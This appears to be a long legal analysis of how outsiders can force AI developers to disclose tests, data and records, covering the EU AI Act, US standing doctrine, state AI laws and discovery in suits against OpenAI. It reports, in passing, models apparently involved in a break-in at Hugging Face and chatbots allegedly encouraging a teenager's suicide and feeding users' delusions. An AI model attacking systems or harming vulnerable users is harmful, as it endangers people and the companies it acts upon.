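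The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of supervising chatbots whose makers trained the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, border control and financial institutions. The original Act had given the AI Office powers over these products but left room for national authorities to act too. If a different company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, a national authority still supervises the app.

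A complaint under Article 85 goes to the "relevant" authority, so one about ChatGPT should now go to the AI Office. The bereaved family could allege that the chatbot broke the Act's ban on AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, though this would be difficult to prove. The same office also supervises the underlying model, so in principle it could investigate both the chatbot and the model. But it has few staff, and they would have to divide their time between a single death and risks to the whole EU.

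### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission consulted its scientific panel of outside experts in its first major inquiry. Henna Virkkunen, its digital policy commissioner, convened the panel on 9 October, and the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent information requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Punto Informatico. Press reports do not describe this advice as a qualified alert or mention a complaint from an outsider. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves during the summer.

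Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, had no special right to complain about the model. Article 89 gives that right to companies that build products with a model, and being attacked by one does not qualify. Hugging Face could still have given the AI Office its evidence informally.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were still assessing the replies. As of 5 December the Commission had not announced the formal proceedings it was reportedly planning.

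Even if the Act does not cover models still being tested, the Commission may have another argument. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this theory some support, since it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

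### Suing the Commission for inaction

If the Commission dropped the inquiries, an outsider could try Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows lawsuits against EU institutions that fail to act. The outsider must first formally call on the Commission to act. If it has not stated its position within two months, the outsider has another two months to go to court.

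The Commission can end a lawsuit over its failure to act by replying, even if it refuses to act. A private person can bring such a lawsuit only if the missing measure would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. A decision to investigate OpenAI would be addressed to OpenAI, so an outsider would have to show that it concerned them directly and individually.

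The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which a German fruit importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut the import duty on clementines. The Court of Justice held that a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The importer's challenge failed because anyone could go into the business of importing clementines.

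By this standard, the academic and the watchdog group have almost no chance, since anyone can study a model or criticise its developer. The bereaved family has suffered a loss that most people have not, but a court would probably still exclude it because a chatbot might affect many other families too.

A downstream provider that had complained under Article 89 of the AI Act would have the best argument for challenging a refusal to investigate. In competition law, EU courts have allowed complainants to challenge the Commission's rejection of their complaints. But competition rules give complainants a defined role in the procedure and let them obtain a formal rejection to take to court. The AI Act does not spell out a similar procedure, so a court might not treat downstream providers the same way.

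People who live in the EU and organisations registered there can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The ombudsman can criticise the Commission for ignoring a complaint but cannot order it to open a case. The Midas Project is an American organisation, so it could not use this route itself.

### Why a data protection complaint is stronger

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who believes that a company has unlawfully processed their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority, which must investigate to an appropriate extent. Under Article 78, the complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or fails to report on its progress or outcome within three months. The complainant can also challenge the authority's decision in court.

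The Court of Justice explained how far this second right goes in a 2023 judgment (joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22). Two Germans had been released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, kept it for three years. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected their complaints and argued that complaints were like petitions, so a court could check only whether it had handled them properly. The Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to review the substance of such decisions in full.

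The Court of Justice held in 2024 (C-768/21) that an authority that finds a breach need not fine the company or take other corrective measures if these are unnecessary, for example because the company has already fixed the problem. But the complainant still gets a reasoned answer that a judge can overturn, which the AI Act does not guarantee.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but gives complainants less power over the regulator. A tribunal can order the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, to make progress on a complaint or report on it. But in *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the commissioner can close a complaint without ruling on whether the company broke the law.

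The GDPR's main limitation for outsiders is that they can complain only about the use of their own data. If ChatGPT invented a crime and attributed it to a real person, that person could complain and challenge the regulator's decision in court. An academic who doubts a developer's tests for biological weapons could not complain, because those tests don't involve the academic's data.

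## Can an outsider sue simply to see inside a model or force a test?

Regulators can ignore most complaints from outsiders, and suing in a US federal court to find out what a developer knows about its model almost never works for someone who has suffered no personal harm. Some state courts are more open to plaintiffs like this, and four nonprofits have asked one in San Francisco to freeze frontier AI development. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue over breaches of the AI Act without proving that anyone lost money.

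### What a federal court requires

The modern test for standing comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused, and that a court order is likely to redress. In *Lujan*, the Endangered Species Act required federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that might threaten a species, but the government exempted projects abroad. A conservation group sued, relying on two members who had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals and hoped to go back. The Supreme Court held that a vague plan to return "some day" was not enough to show an imminent injury.

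The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue to enforce it, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court held that the group's members still needed an injury of their own. Sunstein (1992) argued in *What's Standing After Lujan?* that nothing in the Constitution's text or history stops Congress from giving ordinary citizens a right to sue. On his view, Congress could let anyone sue a developer to obtain its safety tests. But the Court has since made the injury requirement stricter.

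A 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the test applies to AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued to keep the company's products out of the state until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt said that OpenAI had itself called for such measures.

The federal court dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It found the harms Hunt described, such as lost jobs and damage to the Hawaiian language, too speculative and no different for Hunt than for other residents. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not count as a personal stake. The court also doubted that an order against OpenAI would help, because other companies could still offer similar systems in Hawaii. It allowed Hunt to try again. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports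 that in October 2025 a judge told OpenAI to respond to an amended complaint and a new request for an order.

The Hawaii court cited an earlier case about AI's risks to humanity, which a federal judge in California dismissed in 2024. That judge told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The academic who doubts a developer's biological-weapons tests would face the same objection as Hunt, because the academic understands the danger better than most people but is no more exposed to it.

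The bereaved family has the injury that Hunt lacked, so it can sue for money. It would have more trouble getting an order to test the model, because a federal plaintiff needs standing for each remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked a man during a traffic stop. He could still claim damages, but the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an order restricting chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. The family would face the same objection unless another member was still using the chatbot and at risk.

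### Fear of future harm

Most arguments for inspecting frontier models are about harm that has not happened yet. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged a law that expanded US surveillance of foreigners abroad. They worked with people the government might well want to monitor, and some had flown overseas to avoid discussing sensitive matters by phone or email. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. The cost of the flights did not give them standing either, because people cannot create it by spending money to avoid a harm that is not imminent.

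The academic would have to rely on an even longer series of guesses. Someone would have to ask the model for help with a weapon, the model would have to provide that help, the attack would have to succeed, and it would have to reach the academic.

A plaintiff could reply by citing developers' own forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The Court noted in *Clapper* that it had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm. But a forecast for the whole industry doesn't show that one company's model will injure one plaintiff, or that opening the model to inspection would prevent the injury.

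The Supreme Court went further in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the case with the polluting factory example. A credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's files. An imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), but normally cannot support a claim for damages by itself.

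News publishers had a similar problem in a case about training data. Nover's *OpenAI scores a copyright win in court* reported that a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a lawsuit by Raw Story and AlterNet because they could not show harm. The copyright law they used lets private parties sue, but they still had to show harm. The publishers appealed.

Someone in immediate danger can get much further in court. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not give anyone access to the model.

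### A watchdog group's own spending

A watchdog group spends money reading system cards, writing complaints and warning the public. For decades, many lower courts accepted that an organisation could sue if a defendant's conduct had forced it to divert resources from its other work.

The Supreme Court largely ended this route to standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax the rules on an abortion drug. The associations said they had paid for their own studies, petitions and public education. The Court unanimously held that a group cannot "spend its way into standing" (quoted in Duane Morris, *Supreme Court Puts an End to "Resource Drain" Standing*). The Midas Project's work comparing OpenAI's conduct with the company's own frameworks is mostly spending of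 this kind.

The Court also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. If no one has standing to challenge a policy, people can take their objections to Congress, the president or the voters.

An organisation can still sue on behalf of a member who has standing. A group whose members include bereaved parents would therefore be better placed to sue than a group of analysts, but only on claims the parents could bring themselves.

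### Information that a law entitles people to

Courts treat the denial of a Freedom of Information Act request as an injury, and they have applied the same reasoning to other disclosure laws. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two advocacy groups sought the records of an American Bar Association committee that privately advised the government on candidates for judgeships. They sued under a federal law that opens the records of government advisory committees to the public. The Supreme Court held that being refused the records was enough of an injury to let the groups sue, but it ruled against them because it decided that the law did not cover this committee.

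In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters complained to the commission that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, had to register as a political committee and disclose its donors and spending. The commission dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, AIPAC had to publish. They had standing even though every other voter lacked the same information. The usual rule that courts leave enforcement decisions to agencies did not block the suit, because Congress had expressly allowed people to challenge the commission's dismissals in court.

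Suing for information works only if a law grants a right to it. The medical associations in *Hippocratic Medicine* complained that the Food and Drug Administration had not collected and shared enough information about the drug. The Court said they had not pointed to any law requiring the agency to give that information to the public on request.

*TransUnion* also required harm. Some people in that case had received their credit information in the wrong format, and the Court held that they could not sue over this because it had not harmed them. Curiosity might therefore not be enough. An academic would have a stronger case if she could show that the missing test results had prevented a particular study, as would a parent who could show that they had left her unable to judge whether a chatbot was safe for her child.

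The Midas Project's September complaint about the risk ratings missing from OpenAI's system cards resembles *Akins* because both concern information that the public should have. But Congress gave the voters in *Akins* a right to go to court, and SB 53 does not give the Midas Project that right.

### Testers

*Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) allowed some people to sue over a violation they had gone looking for. To check for racial discrimination, a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, and a white tester, Kent Willis, each asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about apartments, though neither wanted to rent one. The company told Willis that it had apartments available and told Coleman that it had none.

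The Supreme Court held that Coleman had standing, whatever her motive, because the Fair Housing Act forbids lying to "any person" about available housing on the basis of race. Willis had been told the truth, so he could not sue as a tester.

The law behind testing a chatbot is different, though the testing may look similar. If an academic gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the academic has found a serious flaw, but the developer has not broken any legal duty to the academic. If a law gave every user a right to a chatbot that refuses such requests, the academic could at least argue that the developer had violated that right. Even then, the lawsuit would start from the model's answers, which the academic already has, not from its weights or the company's internal tests.

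The Court could still narrow the rule for testers. In *Hippocratic Medicine* it called *Havens* an "unusual case". In 2023 it considered whether a disabled woman could sue hotels over missing accessibility information on their websites if she did not plan to stay there. It dismissed the case without deciding that question after she dropped her lawsuit.

### Who can sue under the frontier AI laws

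The new state AI laws mostly do not let private plaintiffs sue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, like SB 53, leave enforcement of developers' duties to state officials. An outsider who thinks one of Illinois's yearly audits was too lenient will not be able to use the law to demand a better one. Federal law does not fill the gap, because private persons cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal law against misleading claims to consumers.

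California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets private persons sue. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs by responding in a human-like way. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and publish details of it online. From July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

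The family could sue under SB 243 if the chatbot counted as a companion and the company had no proper protocol. A court could order the company to adopt one and publish it, but the law does not entitle the family to the tests that would show whether the protocol works. The injury requirement probably excludes the academic and the watchdog group. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

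### State courts and the attempt to freeze frontier AI

The federal Constitution's limits on standing do not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Hunt argued that Hawaii's courts accept technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue as a sufficient stake, but the federal judge replied that the federal test was stricter. Hunt might have fared better in a state court, though Vermont's would not have helped much. In a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary, a judge there used the *Lujan* test to deny a request for emergency relief.

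Organisations can sue more easily in California. Its unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a doctors' association met this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an insurer's policy. The federal Supreme Court rejected much the same argument a year later.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco under the California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. One of the nonprofits, Public Citizen, helped establish the right to sue over withheld information in 1989. The plaintiffs say they have had to divert resources from other planned work, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That argument would probably fail in federal court, but it may well succeed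 in California. Suing five companies at once also helps answer the objection that defeated Hunt, that competitors would carry on regardless.

The groups want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying systems more capable than their current best ones, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own (Nagle, in *Just the Docs*). They argue that frontier development is a public nuisance. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI said that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm that may result from the use of a lawful product", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The judge did not rule on that argument. This time the plaintiffs can also cite harm that has already occurred, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

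No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared. The nonprofits are asking for a freeze, not for records or tests, so even a victory would not necessarily let them see anything. They could seek evidence in discovery if the case survives that long. For now they have had to argue from public material. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely on press reports, executives' remarks and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

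The Midas Project could try a narrower version of this lawsuit. Private plaintiffs, like the state, can use the unfair competition law to sue over a breach of another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled that out. The group could ask for an injunction, perhaps to make OpenAI publish the missing risk ratings. It would first have to show that it had diverted enough of its own resources, and it would face the same unsettled objection as a city attorney, that only the attorney general can enforce SB 53.

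Another possibility is the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, which lets individuals and nonprofits sue over deceptive trade practices involving products they bought "in order to test or evaluate" them. In 2021 the district's highest court allowed an animal welfare group to sue a meat company over its "natural" advertising, even though the group had no injury that would satisfy a federal court. A watchdog group could buy a chatbot subscription, test whether the product matched the company's safety claims and sue if it did not. The law protects consumers, so a claim on the subscription page would make a better target than a technical statement in a system card.

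States have more leverage than any of these plaintiffs. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The judge had not ruled by 12 November, but after Florida's request OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

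### Getting evidence before a lawsuit

Courts have a few ways to order evidence for people who have not yet sued. In US federal courts, Rule 27 lets someone who expects to be in a lawsuit but cannot bring it yet ask for testimony that might otherwise be lost. The judge can also order the other side to produce documents or allow an inspection. Courts generally do not let people use the rule to find out whether they have a claim.

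The family might worry that the company will retire the version of the chatbot their relative used. But the family rarely needs Rule 27, because it can usually sue right away and ask the court to preserve the evidence. The academic cannot use the rule unless they expect to be party to a lawsuit that a federal court could hear.

Texas's Rule 202 is more useful to investigators because it lets people take testimony to investigate a potential claim if a judge finds that the likely benefit outweighs the burden. Texas courts must have jurisdiction over the potential defendant, which could be a problem for someone seeking testimony from a California company.

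Europeans can sometimes get evidence from American companies under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, which lets a US court order a person or company in its district to hand over evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), AMD had complained to the European Commission that Intel was breaking competition law, and it wanted documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that a complainant could apply, that the Commission counted as a tribunal, and that the foreign case need only be within reasonable contemplation. But judges may refuse such requests, and the lower court later refused AMD's.

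A German family preparing to sue OpenAI in Germany could therefore ask a federal court in San Francisco for documents. Someone who had only complained under the AI Act would have a weaker case, because the Act doesn't guarantee complainants the right AMD had to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. The judge would also consider whether the request was too intrusive, so an order to hand over a model's weights is very unlikely.

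English courts can order a person who became mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to give the victim information about it. These *Norwich Pharmacal* orders are named after a 1973 House of Lords case. The owner of a patent on an animal-feed additive knew that someone was importing it illegally, but only the customs authorities knew who. The Lords ordered the authorities to name the importers.

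The victim of a scammer who used an AI-generated voice could ask an English court to order the AI company to identify the customer. Since 2022 the courts have had a specific rule for serving such applications on companies abroad. These orders are much less useful against a developer that is itself accused of causing the harm. A victim's family could instead ask for pre-action disclosure, which covers documents that the company would probably have to disclose if the family sued.

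### Consumer organisations in the EU

EU law lets some organisations sue without an injured plaintiff. Under Directive 2020/1828, member states approve "qualified entities", usually consumer groups, to sue on behalf of consumers. These entities have been able to enforce the AI Act this way since August 2026.

A qualified entity can ask a court to make a company stop an illegal practice without having to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also seek compensation for the consumers affected. To sue in other EU countries, an organisation must be a nonprofit, independent of business interests, and have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months. The Midas Project could not easily qualify from the United States. The Austrian privacy group noyb already has this status, and the directive also covers breaches of the GDPR.

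The family could ask such an organisation to sue a chatbot company under the AI Act's ban on exploiting a person's age or disability. It would be harder to sue over the Act's duties for frontier models, such as assessing systemic risks. A developer would argue that the Commission's exclusive power to enforce those duties rules out consumer lawsuits. The organisation would also have to show that the breach could harm consumers in particular, whereas the academic's worry about biological weapons concerns everyone.

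The directive does not give qualified entities a right to test a model. But once an entity has presented the evidence it can reasonably obtain, the court can order the company to disclose more evidence, within the limits of national law. In Germany, the court can also appoint its own expert to examine the chatbot.

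## What can an injured person obtain once a lawsuit is under way?

An injured person who sues can obtain much more from an AI company than someone who complains to a regulator or sues out of general concern. In the United States, once a case reaches discovery, the claimant can demand internal documents, question employees under oath and ask to have an expert test the product. But the process can take years, and the claimant often has to keep the results secret. From 9 December 2026, EU rules will help people injured by software get evidence from the company that made it.

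### How discovery works in the United States

An injured person who sues a company can demand its records during discovery, but the company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case first, and discovery may have to wait for the ruling. Tawainna Anderson sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that, Anderson says, the app had recommended. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2022, and an appeals court revived it in 2024. Discovery had still not begun when Cen and colleagues reviewed the case for their 2026 paper, so Anderson had not yet been able to demand records of how the algorithm chose the challenge videos.

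Once discovery begins in a federal lawsuit, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. In judging proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. A bereaved family can argue that the case concerns a death and that only the company has the records, while the company can argue that producing them would cost too much. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cen and colleagues cited the legal scholar Linda Mullenix's warning that the rule can protect poorer litigants from richer opponents who try to outspend them, but can also give wealthy defendants an excuse to withhold evidence as too expensive to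 produce.

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the closest thing in US law to a right to inspect an AI model. Under it, one side can ask the other to produce documents and data, or ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" them. A model's weights are data, so a claimant could ask to have an expert query the model or examine its weights on the company's machines. If the company objects, the judge decides whether to allow it.

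Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in a deposition. When they want testimony from the company itself, the company must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person properly.

Protective orders and legal privilege limit what claimants learn. A judge can issue a protective order restricting who sees trade secrets and how they use them. Often only lawyers and outside experts may read the most sensitive documents, so a family's expert might study a safety test that the family cannot see. Legal privilege covers confidential communications with lawyers and much of the work done for a lawsuit. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant says Workday's screening software discriminated against him. Workday had audited the software for bias but refused to hand over the audits because its in-house lawyers had directed them. The judge asked for further arguments. An AI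 company could make the same claim about safety tests that its lawyers ordered after a death.

### How the New York Times searched OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases, and the courts combined them. To prove copying, the publishers needed to know which of their articles were in the training data.

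OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It offered to let the publishers search the data themselves, in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops it would provide. It set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the searches. The court called this arrangement the sandbox.

The publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country to use it. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers said they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they needed (News Plaintiffs, 2026). On 14 November 2024, after they had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results vanished from one of the machines. The publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased the files, while OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much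 of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer rely on it to show where their articles had been used.

Inspection had given the publishers access, but it had also left them to do the work on an unfamiliar system that their opponent controlled. They tried asking OpenAI to admit or deny copying their works individually. OpenAI objected that this amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would run the searches, using two methods:

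- Matching by URL finds pages that came from a publisher's own website, such as nytimes.com.
- Matching by six-word sequences finds any document that contains six consecutive words from a sample the publishers draw from each article.

Each method finds some cases that the other misses. If another website copied an article word for word, the URL search would miss it but the word search should find it. Neither would catch a paraphrase on another site, or a quotation shorter than six words.

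The publishers now argue that much of this effort was unnecessary. Judge Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, to testify again after finding that he had been ill-prepared and that his lawyers' objections had obstructed the questioning. According to the News Plaintiffs, his second deposition in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data and ChatGPT conversations for their content, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. OpenAI denies misleading the court. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the public version of the deposition is largely redacted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

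A claimant who knows less than the company about its records has to trust its description of them. When authors sued Meta, for example, Meta's witness testified that the company could find no evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library, but the download logs turned up later. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs learned of two other internal databases only because a document Meta had handed over linked to them.

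### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's conversations with users, which would show how often it repeated their articles and whether people used it instead of reading the news. They asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this because the other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's main defence, fair use (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). Fair use allows some copying without permission and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Conversations that never quote a newspaper may still show whether ChatGPT competes with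 one. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations, and on 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order.

OpenAI had opposed the order on privacy grounds, writing in a letter to the court that producing the conversations before it had finished removing identifying details would "drastically exacerbate the privacy risk" (OpenAI, 2025). Judge Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards sufficient, none of which required users' consent. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already covered evidence in the case.

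The publishers still had trouble using the conversations. OpenAI had redacted them with an AI tool, and the version it delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, almost a thousand per conversation on average. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

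In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the same order covered parts of the OpenAI president's journal. The judge left the privacy terms for the conversations to a confidential settlement conference, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026). In May OpenAI told the publishers that 78 million of these conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025.

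The publishers asked for sanctions in July. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after they sued, some in breach of a May 2025 preservation order, and that it replaced about a tenth of the sample of 20 million conversations with others. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat as proven that ChatGPT repeated their work on a substantial scale, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay their costs. OpenAI replied in August that it had not broken the preservation order (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It said the publishers were attempting an "end run around proving their case" (MLex (2026), *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*).

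Court sanctions are a claimant's main protection when evidence disappears. Under Rule 37, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from the claimant, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records would have hurt the company. If the company lost the records through carelessness, the judge can only repair the damage to the claimant's case. Intent is hard to prove when the company routinely deletes old data.

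On 2 November 2026, almost three years after the New York Times sued OpenAI, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they or OpenAI should win without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Times said it had spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024 alone. Few injured people could pay for such a lawsuit, although lawyers in death cases often work for a share of any compensation.

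### What a family can get from a chatbot company

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They already had the records most families would want first, because they had found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. Their complaint quotes the conversations at length and alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and drew him away from people who might have helped.

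OpenAI denied responsibility. It said in November 2025 that the family had quoted the conversations selectively and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the judge and the family can check these claims but the public cannot.

Some families need discovery to read the full conversations. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT fed the son's delusions that she was plotting against him. The complaint relies on videos of conversations that he had posted online, and the estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full record.

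Even with every message, the Raines could not tell what OpenAI knew. To learn that, they would need its tests of how the model responded to people in distress, reports of similar conversations, and internal discussions about the safeguards. The Times rulings may help them obtain other users' conversations. If millions of strangers' conversations are relevant to the market for news, a sample of conversations about suicide should be relevant to whether a chatbot's safeguards worked. But these conversations are far more private than questions about the news, so a judge might order a smaller sample, or have a neutral expert read it and report only how often the safeguards failed.

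The Raines would also have trouble testing the model themselves. Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI must preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit, but an expert would probably need its cooperation or a court order to run the model as it was in early 2025, with the same instructions and memory of earlier conversations.

Families have to disclose a lot too. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. Their lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI could argue that friends and relatives might know of other causes of his death, which courts allow defendants to investigate. In the copyright case, OpenAI asked for the prompts the Times had used to make ChatGPT repeat its articles, and for testimony from the consultant who helped, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s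 Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

The Raines' complaint seeks compensation and also asks the court to order changes to ChatGPT and quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor. If the court ordered the audits, outside checks would continue after the case ended, whereas discovery stops with the lawsuit. A settlement could also include audits, but only if OpenAI agreed.

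### When the company holds the proof

The Times had examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles before it sued, but many claimants have much less evidence. Cen and colleagues examined 13 lawsuits or groups of lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. They often found what they call the "privatization of proof", a catch-22 in which the company controls both the evidence and the information that claimants need to justify asking for it in discovery.

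Cen and colleagues collected cases they already knew, cases from a textbook and the news, and others that these led them to. Disputes over evidence often leave no published judgment, so their collection cannot show how often claimants fail. They have better numbers for one program, TrueAllele, which estimates how likely it is that a particular person's DNA is in a mixed sample. They identified 24 criminal cases in which defendants sought its source code, and courts refused in 21 of them.

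Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the same software:

- In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court cancelled an order to disclose the code. It held that the defendant had not shown a specific need for it, since his side could study TrueAllele's method in patents, published articles and validation studies.
- In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order. It noted that the company behind TrueAllele or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies. It also pointed out that a description of a method cannot show whether programmers implemented it correctly.

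*Pickett* is more convincing, because the defendant could cite the hidden flaw that an audit had found in FST, the rival DNA program. The other two courts that ordered disclosure had heard similar arguments. A flaw found in one program can therefore help people get access to another, but someone must first get access to the flawed program.

The company in *Pickett* had offered to let the defendant's expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes, with an automatic $1 million liability for a breach. The court found these terms too burdensome to allow meaningful review.

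These figures probably make the odds look worse than they are for a family suing a chatbot company. TrueAllele's maker was not a party to the criminal cases, and courts are more reluctant to demand secrets from a company outside the case than from a defendant. OpenAI is a defendant in the Raines' case. The comparison fits better when an injured person sues only an employer or hospital that used another company's AI model.

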